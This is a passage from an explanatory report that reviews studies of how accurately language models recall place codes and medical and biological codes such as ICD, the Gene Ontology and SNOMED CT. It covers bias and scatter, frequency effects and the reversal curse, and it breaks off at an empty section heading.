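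The probes suggest that tuning doesn't necessarily erase the information stored in a model. Decoupes and Guille found that tuning made coordinates harder to read from the hidden states of Llama models but made little difference for most Mistral and Qwen models. Even in Llama, the information may still be there in a form that a simple probe can't read. The probes did better when the prompt contained a question about the town rather than just its name, and they generally did best with a French question asking for the coordinates.

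All these models date from 2023 to 2025, and most are small compared with the leading closed models. Li found that larger models answer more questions about obscure facts, so the largest current models probably do better on obscure places too, but we can't tell from these results how much better.

### Asking about one monument a hundred times

An average over many places mixes different kinds of error. To separate them, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the coordinates of a single place 100 times each, with a plain zero-shot prompt. They chose St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria, because a column, unlike a county, has an exact position.

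Repeated answers can be wrong in two ways. Random error, or scatter, is how widely the answers spread around their own average. Systematic error, or bias, is the distance from that average to the true position. The two combine into the overall error, a kind of average called the root mean square:

(overall error)² = (bias)² + (scatter)²

Combining the north–south and east–west errors that Abbasi and colleagues measured gives these results:

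| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 218 m | 316 m |
| Scatter | 156 m | 24 m |
| Overall error | 268 m | 317 m |

Averaging repeated answers removes most of the scatter but none of the bias. The average of GPT-4o's 100 answers was still 218 metres off, and averaging barely reduced Gemini's error. Gemini's answers agreed closely with one another but had a larger error than GPT-4o's, so close agreement between a model's answers does not show that they are accurate.

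Both models placed the column too far north. Several famous landmarks, including the Golden Roof, stand in that direction, and Abbasi and colleagues suggest that these landmarks bias the estimates northward. This is plausible, but it is based on the map around one monument. The prompt also asked for six decimal places, which would fix a position to within about 10 centimetres. Because the errors were hundreds of metres, the last few digits of each answer were meaningless.

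An error of 300 metres is acceptable for many purposes, since it would put a flood in the right town and nearly always in the right county. But Innsbruck is a well-known city, and the result for one of its monuments doesn't show how accurately these models would locate a village.

Bias does more harm when the answer is a category instead of a point. Abbasi and colleagues laid a grid of 840 points, 10 km apart, over Austria and asked models which of the nine federal states each point was in. They asked each question five times and kept the most common answer. GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 86%. Both scores are well above the 23% a model could get by always answering Lower Austria, the state with the most points.

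But GPT-4o's mistakes were spread very unevenly across states. It assigned only 47% of the points in the state of Salzburg to the correct state. It got every point in neighbouring Tyrol right, but also assigned about 44 points to Tyrol that belonged elsewhere. An analyst who used answers like these to count floods by state would count too many in Tyrol and too few in Salzburg, and collecting more reports would not correct the error.

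The models' biases differed between tasks. When Abbasi and colleagues asked for the elevation of the same 840 points, GPT-4o's answers were on average 114 metres too low and Gemini's 44 metres too low. Gemini had the smaller bias and slightly more scatter, the opposite of the result in Innsbruck. Both models also made errors of more than 1,000 metres in each direction. A correction based on one kind of question may therefore be useless for another.

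### From country to county

*Should We Ask an LLM?*, a 2026 study by Welscher, Smith and colleagues, tested nine open-weight models on local news articles with one place name marked in each. The models had to return the country, the state or province, and the county or district as JSON. The task closely resembles the Travis County prompt, except that the fields held names instead of codes. As in other extraction tasks, the model can use the text to help it place the name, so the task combines reading with recall.

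Accuracy fell as the areas got smaller. Across 4,381 place names, the best F1 scores were 0.99 for countries, 0.92 for states or provinces and 0.87 for counties or districts. The scoring was somewhat generous because it accepted any name roughly similar to the right one, so "Clay County" would count as a match for "Clay". Model size was a poor guide to performance. The largest model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE with 42 billion parameters, came last at every level, with an F1 score of 0.58 for counties, while Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion, had the best average.

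The county score matters for codes because a model that picks the wrong county will normally write the wrong code, even if it has memorized the entire FIPS list. Mistakes in recalling the digits add further errors.

As the areas got smaller, some models, such as Mistral's Magistral 24B, mainly left more fields empty, while others, such as Qwen3 14B, mainly wrote more wrong names. F1 penalizes both errors similarly, though a wrong name usually does more harm in a database than an empty field.

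Nearly all the models had trouble with certain places. On average, they missed the district for 90% of the names in Gori, a municipality in the country of Georgia, and the province for 82% of those in Gaza. Welscher and colleagues suggest that the models mistook Georgia for the US state. This doesn't fit well with their scoring rules, which define a miss as a field left empty, because a model that had mixed up the two Georgias would more likely have named an American county. The scores mostly reflect performance on North America, where about 3,300 of the place names in the collection were located.

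### Which parts of the world do models know best?

*Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, a 2025 study by Stillman and Kruspe, covered the world more evenly. They picked 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries and asked four open-weight models to name the country and give its ISO code. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of points matched to the right country. The fourth, the older Llama 2 7B, was right for only 7% of points overall.

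| Continent | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 66% | 24% | 56% |
| North America | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| Oceania | 48% | 35% | 41% |
| South America | 47% | 30% | 27% |
| Asia | 39% | 13% | 28% |
| Africa | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| All countries | 40% | 18% | 29% |

Africa came last of these six continents for every model. Uneven training text is a likelier cause of the gap between Africa and Europe than country size, since European countries are generally smaller and should therefore be harder to identify from a random point. Decoupes and Guille note that only about 19% of the documents in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers often use for training, can be tied to a location. Those documents clearly overrepresent cities, prosperous regions and English-speaking areas.

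Llama 8B named a country on the right continent for 79% of the African points, but it tended to name the wrong country. It answered South Africa and Mozambique especially often. Llama 70B was more biased toward countries with large economies and populations. The correlation between how often it named a country and the country's population was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It also did much worse than Llama 8B overall, despite being larger. The reason isn't clear, but Stillman and Kruspe ran it with 8-bit weights, which may have reduced its performance.

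These percentages don't apply directly to extraction. A random point in the countryside may never have appeared in any text, so the model has to estimate its country from places that were in its training text, whereas a news report normally names the country or at least a town. The regional pattern is more likely to carry over, because a model trained on little text about a region has had few chances to learn that region's codes.

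The instructions allowed the models to answer "not available" when they couldn't recall the answer, but they rarely did. Missing or invalid country codes made up less than 2% of every model's output, even though most of the countries they named were wrong. The low figure also means that the models almost always wrote a real ISO code. It may not include cases where a model named one country and gave the code of another, so the true error rate for codes could be somewhat higher.

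### Choosing a code from a table

In *From Text to Maps*, Harrod, Bhandari and Anastasopoulos (2024) give a more favourable account of how well models handle geographic codes. They extracted records of outbreaks of Rift Valley fever, a disease that spreads from livestock to people, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash add a region code to each record. The codes came from GADM, a database of the world's administrative boundaries.

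The prompt contained the GADM table for the whole country, along with the record and its source passage, so the model didn't have to remember the codes. It had to choose the right row and explain its choice. This still required some knowledge of geography, since one record gave the location only as "Aleg Hospital Center" and the table lists regions, not hospitals.

Harrod and colleagues read the model's explanations and found them generally accurate. They had no reference answers and gave no percentage, so the result can't be compared with the 81% for Austrian states or the 0.87 for counties. When the model couldn't identify a small region, it often gave the code of a larger region that contained it, which Stillman and Kruspe's models rarely did. The prompt had told it to do this instead of guessing. This kept the part of the location the model could identify, which would have been lost if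 it had answered "Not available".

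## How well do models recall medical and biological codes?

Medical and biological codes give a cleaner measure of recall than places do. Each scheme has a complete official list, so a program can mark every answer right or wrong without anyone having to pick a reference point or decide how many miles of error to allow. The program can also tell an invented code from a real code given for the wrong term. Many of the codes, such as those of the Gene Ontology, are arbitrary, so a model that gives the right one has almost certainly memorized it.

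*From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) compares arbitrary codes with gene symbols, which resemble the names they stand for. The symbol for tumor protein p53 is TP53, whereas the code for tremor in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms, is HP:0001337. The researchers sampled each scheme evenly, from its most common identifiers to its rarest. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

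| Identifier requested | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol | 73.7 | 88.9 | 95.3 |
| Gene Ontology code | 2.4 | 17.5 | 35.6 |
| Human Phenotype Ontology code | 0.4 | 4.7 | 8.8 |

The gap may be partly because biologists write gene symbols far more often than phenotype codes. But even the small Llama model got most of the symbols right, which suggests that it could often construct them from the proteins' names.

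The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for records and billing, falls between these extremes. Its tenth revision, ICD-10, puts mental disorders under the letter F and depression under F32. A model that recalls the category therefore only has to get the last characters right.

### A hundred thousand labels

*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this kind, though it is a little old now. It tested whether four models could give the codes of about 100,000 terms. These included the whole Gene Ontology and all 15,543 terms of Uberon, a vocabulary of animal anatomy. The rest were the 11,494 ICD-10 terms with shorter codes, which stand for less specific diseases, and a sample of 30,000 Wikidata entries, some popular and some obscure.

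All the prompts were zero-shot. The three chat models got an instruction such as "Provide the GO ID for the label 'kidney development'" and were told to write nothing else. Pythia-12B, an open model that only continues text, got a sentence that broke off where the code should come. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each token choice, to zero. They had tested other wordings on 100 terms and found little difference. The table gives the percentage of codes that each model got exactly right.

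| Scheme | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 24.9 | 37.5 |
| Gene Ontology | 0.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Uberon | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Wikidata | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both GPT models were the June 2023 versions. Wikidata's score is low, even though the database is well known, because people who write about its entries rarely include the ID. Pythia's training text included papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, but 15,494 of the 15,543 Uberon codes appear nowhere in PubMed, which explains Pythia's score of zero on Uberon.

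GPT-4 appears to have learned many real Gene Ontology codes without reliably learning which term each one belongs to. Only 7.6% of its errors were invented codes, and the other 92% were real codes that belonged to other terms. Fewer than one in 200 of the possible seven-digit numbers is a real code, so random digits would almost never produce this result, although real codes cluster in certain ranges and a model that had learned those ranges would hit them more often. The misassigned codes also tended to belong to terms with names similar to the right one. On average, the two names shared about a third of their words. For example, "heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share "heart" and "morphogenesis".

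Invented codes made up a larger share of errors on schemes other than the Gene Ontology. They accounted for 15.9% of GPT-4's errors on Uberon, 15.1% on Wikidata and 30.2% on ICD-10, and for 53.6% of Pythia's errors on ICD-10. Searching the official list would catch invented codes, but the share of errors caught this way depends heavily on the scheme and is small for the Gene Ontology.

The models also reused codes for many terms. GPT-4 gave 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 Gene Ontology terms, and Pythia gave 30 for all the terms in Uberon.

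Bombieri and colleagues then used Google to count the web pages that contain both the label and the code for each term in the Gene Ontology and ICD-10. They sorted the terms into 50 groups, from the rarest pairings to the most common, and compared each group's frequency with the models' accuracy. For GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98 on the Gene Ontology and 0.92 on ICD-10. The lowest for any model was 0.69, for Pythia on ICD-10. In some of the most common groups, GPT-4 got every Gene Ontology code right.

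Frequency predicts any single answer much less well than the correlation of 0.98 suggests, because these correlations compare averages over groups of codes, which smooths out the differences between individual codes. Web counts are also only a stand-in for the training text, most of which is secret. For Pythia, the researchers had a better measure, the number of pairings in PubMed, and its correlation with accuracy on the Gene Ontology was 0.87.

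Their last experiment tested whether a model that has really memorized a code keeps giving the same answer. They took 20 terms from each group, or 1,000 per scheme, and left out GPT-4 to save money. They sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero, then at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, then in English, Italian, German, French and Spanish. If M prompts produced U different answers, the stability score was

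stability = 1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

Three different codes from the five languages, for example, give 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Repeating the prompt at temperature zero did not help tell right codes from wrong ones, because the models gave the same code nearly every time. Changing the temperature or the language worked better. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, the correlation between a group's stability and its accuracy was 0.95 across temperatures and 0.85 across languages. The weakest correlation was 0.54, for Gemini on ICD-10 across languages. These correlations use group averages, and a stable answer can still be wrong, as Gemini's were for the column in Innsbruck.

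### Near misses in billing codes

American hospitals have a practical interest in how well models recall codes, because insurers pay them according to codes. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, collected every distinct diagnosis and procedure code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York used in a year. They gave models each code's official description and asked for the code. ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM are the detailed American versions of the ICD, and CPT is the American list of medical procedures. The table gives the percentage of exact matches in December 2023.

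| Model | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9 | 33.9 | 49.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.9 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

All of these models are obsolete, and the study is now mainly useful for showing how they failed. GPT-4 gave 10,492 wrong ICD-10-CM codes. Of these, 18.5% didn't exist, and 12.7% were real but too vague to bill, like a heading that covers several specific diagnoses. The remaining 68.8% were billable codes for the wrong condition, so checking that each code exists and is billable would not have caught them.

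GPT-4's errors in ICD-10-CM codes were most likely after the third character, where the code moves from the general category to the detail. In 86.5% of its wrong answers, at least three characters in a row were right. Bombieri and colleagues found almost no shared wording between right and wrong ICD-10 terms, which is hard to reconcile with this pattern.

Two doctors also graded a sample by hand to see how much the errors mattered. Of GPT-4's 46 wrong ICD-10-CM codes in that sample, about five meant the same thing as the right code, six were correct but too general, and the rest, roughly three-quarters, were wrong in substance. GPT-3.5 more often gave a code that was too general, which accounted for 18.5% of its errors on ICD-10-CM and 29.9% on ICD-9-CM.

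Some of the errors were strange. GPT-3.5 used each of its wrong ICD-10-CM codes 94 times on average, compared with about four times for GPT-4. When nearly all the models got a procedure wrong, their most common answer was 84120, the code for a urine porphyrin test, and Soroush and colleagues could find no reason for this. They also found that, for some descriptions, no rewording of the prompt produced the right code.

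The scores in the table count every code equally, including thousands that the hospitals used only a few times. By that measure, GPT-4 got about a third of the codes right in 2023. The doctors' sample favoured the codes that Mount Sinai used most, and on it GPT-4 got 75.5% of the ICD-10-CM codes and 83.5% of the procedures exactly right. The score on common codes would matter more to a hospital choosing software, except for patients with unusual conditions.

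### Eight open models and five classifications

Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, ran a similar test on eight open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They covered ICD-10 and the Gene Ontology, and added ICD-11 (the newest ICD revision), ATC (drugs) and ICF (disability and everyday functioning). They prompted the models in four ways: zero-shot, with three worked examples, with chain-of-thought (reasoning step by step before answering), and with a related method called self-talk.

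Llama 3.1 70B did best. The table compares it with Qwen2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, by the percentage of official descriptions for which each model wrote the exact code.

| Classification | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, step by step | Qwen, zero-shot | Qwen, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 3.1 | 17.6 |
| ATC | 28.0 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Gene Ontology | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
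| ICF | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| ICD-11 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning step by step made Qwen more than five times as accurate on ICD-10 codes but barely changed Llama's accuracy on them, and Llama lost most of its accuracy on drug codes. Worked examples were no more reliable at improving accuracy. These results are compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall facts, because that finding came from models trained to reason, and most of the eight models tested here were not.

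Size alone doesn't explain the results either. Llama recalled ten times as many ICD-10 codes as Qwen under the zero-shot prompt. Its score was also about twenty times what Soroush and colleagues found for Llama 2 70B, although the two tests used different lists of codes. The main reason for this improvement is probably that Meta trained the newer Llama on far more text. Medical training helped less than one might hope. MedGemma 27B, a Google model built for medicine, scored 7.1% on ICD-10 zero-shot, while Mistral Small 3.2, a general model with 24 billion parameters, scored 19.5%.

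Every model did very poorly on ICD-11. Llama got 91 of 30,966 codes right. The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 only in 2019, so its codes have had less time to spread through the web, and knowledge of ICD-10 doesn't carry over. Type 2 diabetes, for example, is E11 in ICD-10 but 5A11 in ICD-11. Across all models, prompts and both directions of questioning, 99.2% of ICD-11 codes were never recalled correctly, while about two-thirds of ICD-10 codes were recalled correctly at least once.

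The second direction was to give the model a code and ask for its official description. Llama wrote the exact description for 2,131 ICD-10 codes, but it had produced the correct code from the description for only 942 of these, even though both questions concern the same pair.

Some mismatch is unavoidable because the test counted even a good paraphrase of the official description as wrong. That could explain why Llama often got the code right but the description wrong, but not the 1,189 cases in which it got the description right and the code wrong. When Llama got a description right, it also got the code right 44% of the time, not much above its 32% for ICD-10 as a whole. Lunardi and colleagues suspect the "reversal curse", Berglund and colleagues' term for a model's failure to learn "B is A" from text that says "A is B".

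A model may write a correct code but misstate what it stands for. *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 had to predict 20 ICD codes for a patient and got three right. One was O34.13, which covers a benign tumor of the uterus in pregnancy, but GPT-5 explained it as a code for a scar on the uterus. This is a single case, but it is a reason not to accept or reject a code based only on whether the model's explanation fits the patient.

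Llama's errors, like GPT-4's, were usually close to the correct code. Lunardi and colleagues counted the steps between the wrong and correct codes in each classification's tree. For ICD-10, the models' averages ranged from 2.9 to 4.8 steps, out of a possible 14. In 290 of 320 combinations of model, classification, prompt and direction, the errors were significantly closer to the correct code than random codes would have been. Codes that are almost right may be good enough for a rough count of diseases by type, but not for joining tables.

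### Frontier models of late 2025 and early 2026

More capable models still make both kinds of error. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SNOMED CT, a very detailed vocabulary for medical records. In the setting closest to pure recall, they gave the model a hospital discharge summary with the relevant phrases already marked and asked for each phrase's code. The table breaks down the models' answers by percentage.

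| Answer | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right code | 29.8 | 38.8 | 45.3 |
| Real code, but not the expected one | 55.9 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| Not in the US edition | 14.3 | 19.3 | 13.6 |

The top two rows need some caution because most of the reference answers came from software sold for this task by Emtelligent, the researchers' employer. A model that chose a slightly broader or narrower code than the software did would have been marked wrong. Born and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say they were mainly interested in invented codes. The bottom row is much safer because it depends only on the official list.

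The set-up may also have made the models look worse than they are. They had to code 50 phrases per request with only brief reasoning, and the prompt required a numeric code for every phrase, with no option to leave one blank. However, longer reasoning lowered accuracy in the researchers' trials.

SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit calculated from the digits before it, as on a credit card. Nearly all the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. The models had learned what a SNOMED code looks like but not how to calculate the check digit. Around 4% of the distinct codes they gave were real but retired, an easy mistake for a model whose training text mixes several editions. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code from another scheme, the same kind of error as confusing FIPS 10-4 country codes with ISO 3166 ones. For the blood measurement MCV it gave 787-2, which is the correct code in LOINC, a vocabulary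 of laboratory tests.

These results make it unlikely that the problem disappeared with GPT-4. They don't show how much has changed since, because no study gave the same list of codes to both generations of models. The scores near zero on Uberon and Wikidata come from models of 2023 and 2024, and those on ICD-11 come from open models of up to 72 billion parameters. None of the recall tests includes a model released after early 2026. GPT-4's score on ICD-10-CM rose from 27.5% to 33.9% between its March and November 2023 versions. The best current models would very probably score above 12.7% on the Gene Ontology, but any estimate of the margin would be a guess.

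### Coding a whole note

Most people who want medical codes start from a doctor's note rather than an official description. Before recalling a code, the model must determine which conditions the note establishes, which of them belong on the record, and how specific to be. A low score on this task can therefore result from poor reading as easily as from poor memory.

Simmons, Takkavatakarn and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting International Classification of Diseases Codes from Clinical Documentation*, gave 50 hospital notes to six models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 agreed best with the human coder, at 15.2%, less than half its score on bare descriptions. The human extracted 165 distinct codes from the notes, and Llama 2 70B extracted 658. The researchers examined five of the notes and found that 60% of GPT-4's discrepancies involved diagnoses that no doctor had confirmed. Perfect recall of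 codes wouldn't fix these errors, because they break the rules of coding. For Claude 2.1, hallucinations accounted for 35% of discrepancies. These percentages are rough because they come from only five notes.

One experiment comes close to separating the two skills. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could ask unlimited questions of a simulated source that had the official descriptions of the correct diagnoses but did not reveal any codes. The model still reached an F1 score of only 44 out of 100 on one set of notes. The paper attributes this largely to the last step, turning a description into one of about 70,000 codes. A system that looked up descriptions in an index did better.

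The paper's example of an error is M54.50, where the answer key had M54.5, low back pain. M54.50 became a valid code in October 2021, when the US edition split M54.5 into more specific codes, so the answer may have been marked wrong because it matched a newer edition than the key. Even with a complete official list, recall can be measured accurately only if the model's answers and the answer key are based on the same edition.

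With whole notes, it is also hard again to decide which codes are correct, because a model can disagree with one competent coder and match another. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (2026) compares two people's codes for the same notes and treats part of the difference as style, such as how much detail each coder prefers.

Very recent models have been scored on coding whole records, but not on bare recall. Vals AI's *MedCode*, a benchmark updated in October 2026, tests models on assigning ICD-10-CM codes to 2,755 hospital stays. Claude Opus 5 leads with 63.6%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 59.1% and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.8%. The two professional coders who labelled each record could use a lookup tool, while the models got the records and a prompt.

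Most errors on the benchmark were diagnoses that a model left out completely, and even the best models did poorly when they only had to get the general category right, so the 36% that Claude Opus 5 missed is not a measure of the codes it doesn't know. Newer models don't reliably score higher. GPT-6 Astra has 48.5% and the older GPT-5.1 has 52.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 is nearly 14 points behind Claude Opus 5. These newer models can probably still recall common codes, such as the one for high blood pressure. A better guess is that they differ in how many conditions they report.

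Further training can improve the whole process. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), Llama 3 70B's F1 score for exact ICD-10-CM codes rose from 0.18 zero-shot to 0.70 after training on artificial notes paired with their codes. The test notes were also artificial, so real notes would probably be harder.

Models do much better when they only have to choose a code. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026) tested 33 models on short clinical phrases in Portuguese, with search results that contained candidate primary care codes, and 28 had F1 scores above 0.8. These scores aren't fairly comparable with the others, because primary care uses far fewer codes than a hospital does and a phrase is easier to read than a note.

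## What predicts whether a recalled value is right?

A new field in an extraction prompt usually has no benchmark, but a few of its properties can roughly predict how often a model will fill it correctly. The best-supported predictor is exposure, or how often the value appeared in the training text alongside the thing it belongs to. Bombieri and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy closely tracked web frequency across groups of Gene Ontology terms, although common and rare terms also differ in other ways, such as the length of their names.

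### How often the code appears

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) compared several explanations at once in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell. GPT-4o got 8.8% of the phenotype codes and 17.8% of the Gene Ontology codes right, and Llama got 9.3% and 16.7%.

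The researchers then tested nine possible predictors of a right answer. Four measured use: how often the term appears in PubMed Central (an archive of full biomedical papers), how often its code appears there, how many times database curators had used the term to describe a disease or protein, and whether they had never used it at all. The other five covered the length of the term, the digits of the code and the term's place in the hierarchy. A logistic regression combined them:

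log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

Here p is the probability that the model gives the right code, each x is a predictor, and each b is a weight fitted to the results. Hier and colleagues put the predictors on a common scale to compare their weights. For the Gene Ontology, code frequency had the largest weight. For phenotypes, the number of uses by curators had the largest weight, and code frequency mattered less, perhaps because the two measures overlap. The term's length and place in the hierarchy made little difference.

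How often a term's name appears is a poor substitute for how often its code appears. Phenotype terms average about 30,900 search hits in PubMed Central, compared with about 4,000 for Gene Ontology terms. But the phenotype codes average only 1.1 hits, compared with 9.9 for the Gene Ontology codes. Doctors often write "tremor" but almost never add its code, HP:0001337. Both models did about twice as well on the Gene Ontology, despite its less familiar terms.

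Curators had never used 40.4% of the phenotype terms or 54.4% of the Gene Ontology terms. The models matched only 0.3% of these unused phenotype terms (about 23 of nearly 7,700) and 0.4% of the unused Gene Ontology terms to the right code. Even among the terms curators had used, GPT-4o got only about 15% of phenotype terms and 39% of Gene Ontology terms right, as estimated from the totals.

The regression ranks terms well but is less useful for identifying which answers to trust. Given one phenotype term that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the regression gave the right one a higher chance of success about 95% of the time. However, it predicted success for only 48% of the terms that GPT-4o got right. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but predicting failure for every term would have scored 91%.

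Unexpectedly, both models did better on phenotype codes that begin with 000, even after the regression allowed for the other predictors. Hier and colleagues suggest that the models split these codes into tokens more regularly. Another possibility is that low numbers tend to belong to older terms, which have had longer to spread. Neither explanation obviously accounts for why the effect was negligible for the Gene Ontology.

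### Rare facts, then and now

These results are correlations. The best evidence that exposure causes recall comes from an older paper by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They used models with public training text, so they could count the documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

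The document count predicted accuracy only when it counted documents that mentioned both names. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents that mentioned only Dante or only Florence did not predict accuracy. This fits the finding that a common phenotype name did not make up for a rare code.

To test whether questions about rare facts are just harder, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then trained a second model on the same collection after deleting all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the total. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, because the first already did badly on those.

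Most people can't count training documents, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page, which anyone can look up. On its 14,000 questions, the best GPT-3 model got 35% right overall but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. That was only slightly better than the much smaller GPT-Neo, which has 6 billion parameters and got about 15% of those 4,000 right.

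Kandpal and colleagues found more benefit from model size. Larger models did steadily better on rare facts, but the gains were so gradual that they estimated a model would need a quadrillion parameters to match people. Another passage in their paper puts the figure at a quintillion.

Models have improved on rare facts without growing anywhere near that large. Li's uncertain estimate for GPT-5.5 was under five trillion parameters. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

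Popularity still predicts errors in strong models, but on this test it affects whether a model can recall a fact much more than whether the fact is stored. Codes may be different, since many phenotype codes appear in almost no papers.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that searches a model's own training data for a document relevant to the question and puts it in the prompt. This helped considerably with questions that had few relevant documents in that data, even though the model had already trained on those documents.

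### Codes that resemble names

A model can sometimes get a value right with little exposure if the value resembles the name. Pericharla and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which means training it further on a small set of examples. For each of three identifier schemes, they took 200 pairs of a name and its identifier, wrote each pair as a question in five wordings, and trained the model on the full set of questions 20 times. They then tested it on those pairs and on pairs left out of the fine-tuning.

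The table shows the percentage of answers that changed. A gain is an answer that was wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and a loss is the reverse.

| Question | Gains, trained pairs | Gains, other pairs | Losses, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype term to code | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 77.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
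| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0 | 13.9 | 6.0 |

The model memorized most of the Gene Ontology codes it trained on, but on the others it lost slightly more correct answers than it gained. One would expect this because the codes are arbitrary, and learning that the nucleus is GO:0005634 gives no clue to the code for any other part of the cell. Gene symbols follow habits of abbreviation, so practice with some can help with others, but the net improvement on pairs it hadn't trained on was modest, at 2.4 points in one direction and 7.9 in the other.

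The result for phenotype codes is harder to explain, since they are as arbitrary as Gene Ontology codes and the model trained on them just as often. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Gene Ontology codes are more common in papers, so the model may have partly learned them already, and fine-tuning may have strengthened that knowledge. But the researchers used only one set of training settings, and they cite others who had more success with phenotype codes after up to 100 passes.

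Pericharla and colleagues also compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model uses to represent each name and identifier. Protein names were more similar to their own gene symbols than to other gene symbols, with average scores of 0.54 and 0.48 on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Phenotype and Gene Ontology terms were no closer to their own codes than to other codes. They suggest that an identifier starts to work like a word once it is common enough. But gene symbols are both far more common than the codes and spelled more like the names, so this comparison can't separate the effect of frequency from that of spelling. A common code that doesn't resemble its name, such as a telephone area code, would be a better test.

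### From the code back to the name

Accuracy also depends on which half of the pair the model has to supply. Pericharla and colleagues tested each pair in both directions, and GPT-4o was much more accurate when it was given the name.

| Scheme | Name to identifier | Identifier to name |
|---|---|---|
| Gene symbols | 95.3% | 59.7% |
| Gene Ontology | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| Human Phenotype Ontology | 8.8% | 0.2% |

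(GPT-4o's Gene Ontology score here is twice what Hier and colleagues found. The likely reason is that Pericharla and colleagues drew on only 1,839 terms, which is almost exactly the number that curators had used.)

This is an example of the reversal curse, which follows from how training works. When a paper contains "ataxia (HP:0001251)", the model learns to predict the code from the name, because the name comes first. That adjustment raises p(code | name), the probability of the code given the name. Answering the reverse question requires p(name | code). In probability theory, each can be calculated from the other:

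p(name | code) = p(code | name) × p(name) / p(code)

A language model needs to have learned the reverse direction too, usually from text in which the code comes first, because it doesn't perform this calculation when it answers.

Part of the gap probably comes from scoring correct paraphrases of a name as wrong, as in Lunardi and colleagues' two-way test.

The reversal curse is weaker in newer models. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 in reverse about facts it had encoded, it recalled 74% without reasoning, about 9 percentage points fewer than in the original direction. With reasoning, the gap narrowed to 2 points. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was not clearly harder for any of the 13 models, and it was easier for nine. Models therefore seem to store the connection in a form they can recognize in either direction, but have trouble producing the answer in reverse.

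Extraction normally goes from name to code, which is the easier direction for biomedical terms because papers put the name first. This direction may be harder for county codes, because many official tables put the code in the first column. A model trained mainly on those tables may have seen "48453" followed by "Travis County" more often than the reverse.

### When the right answer changes

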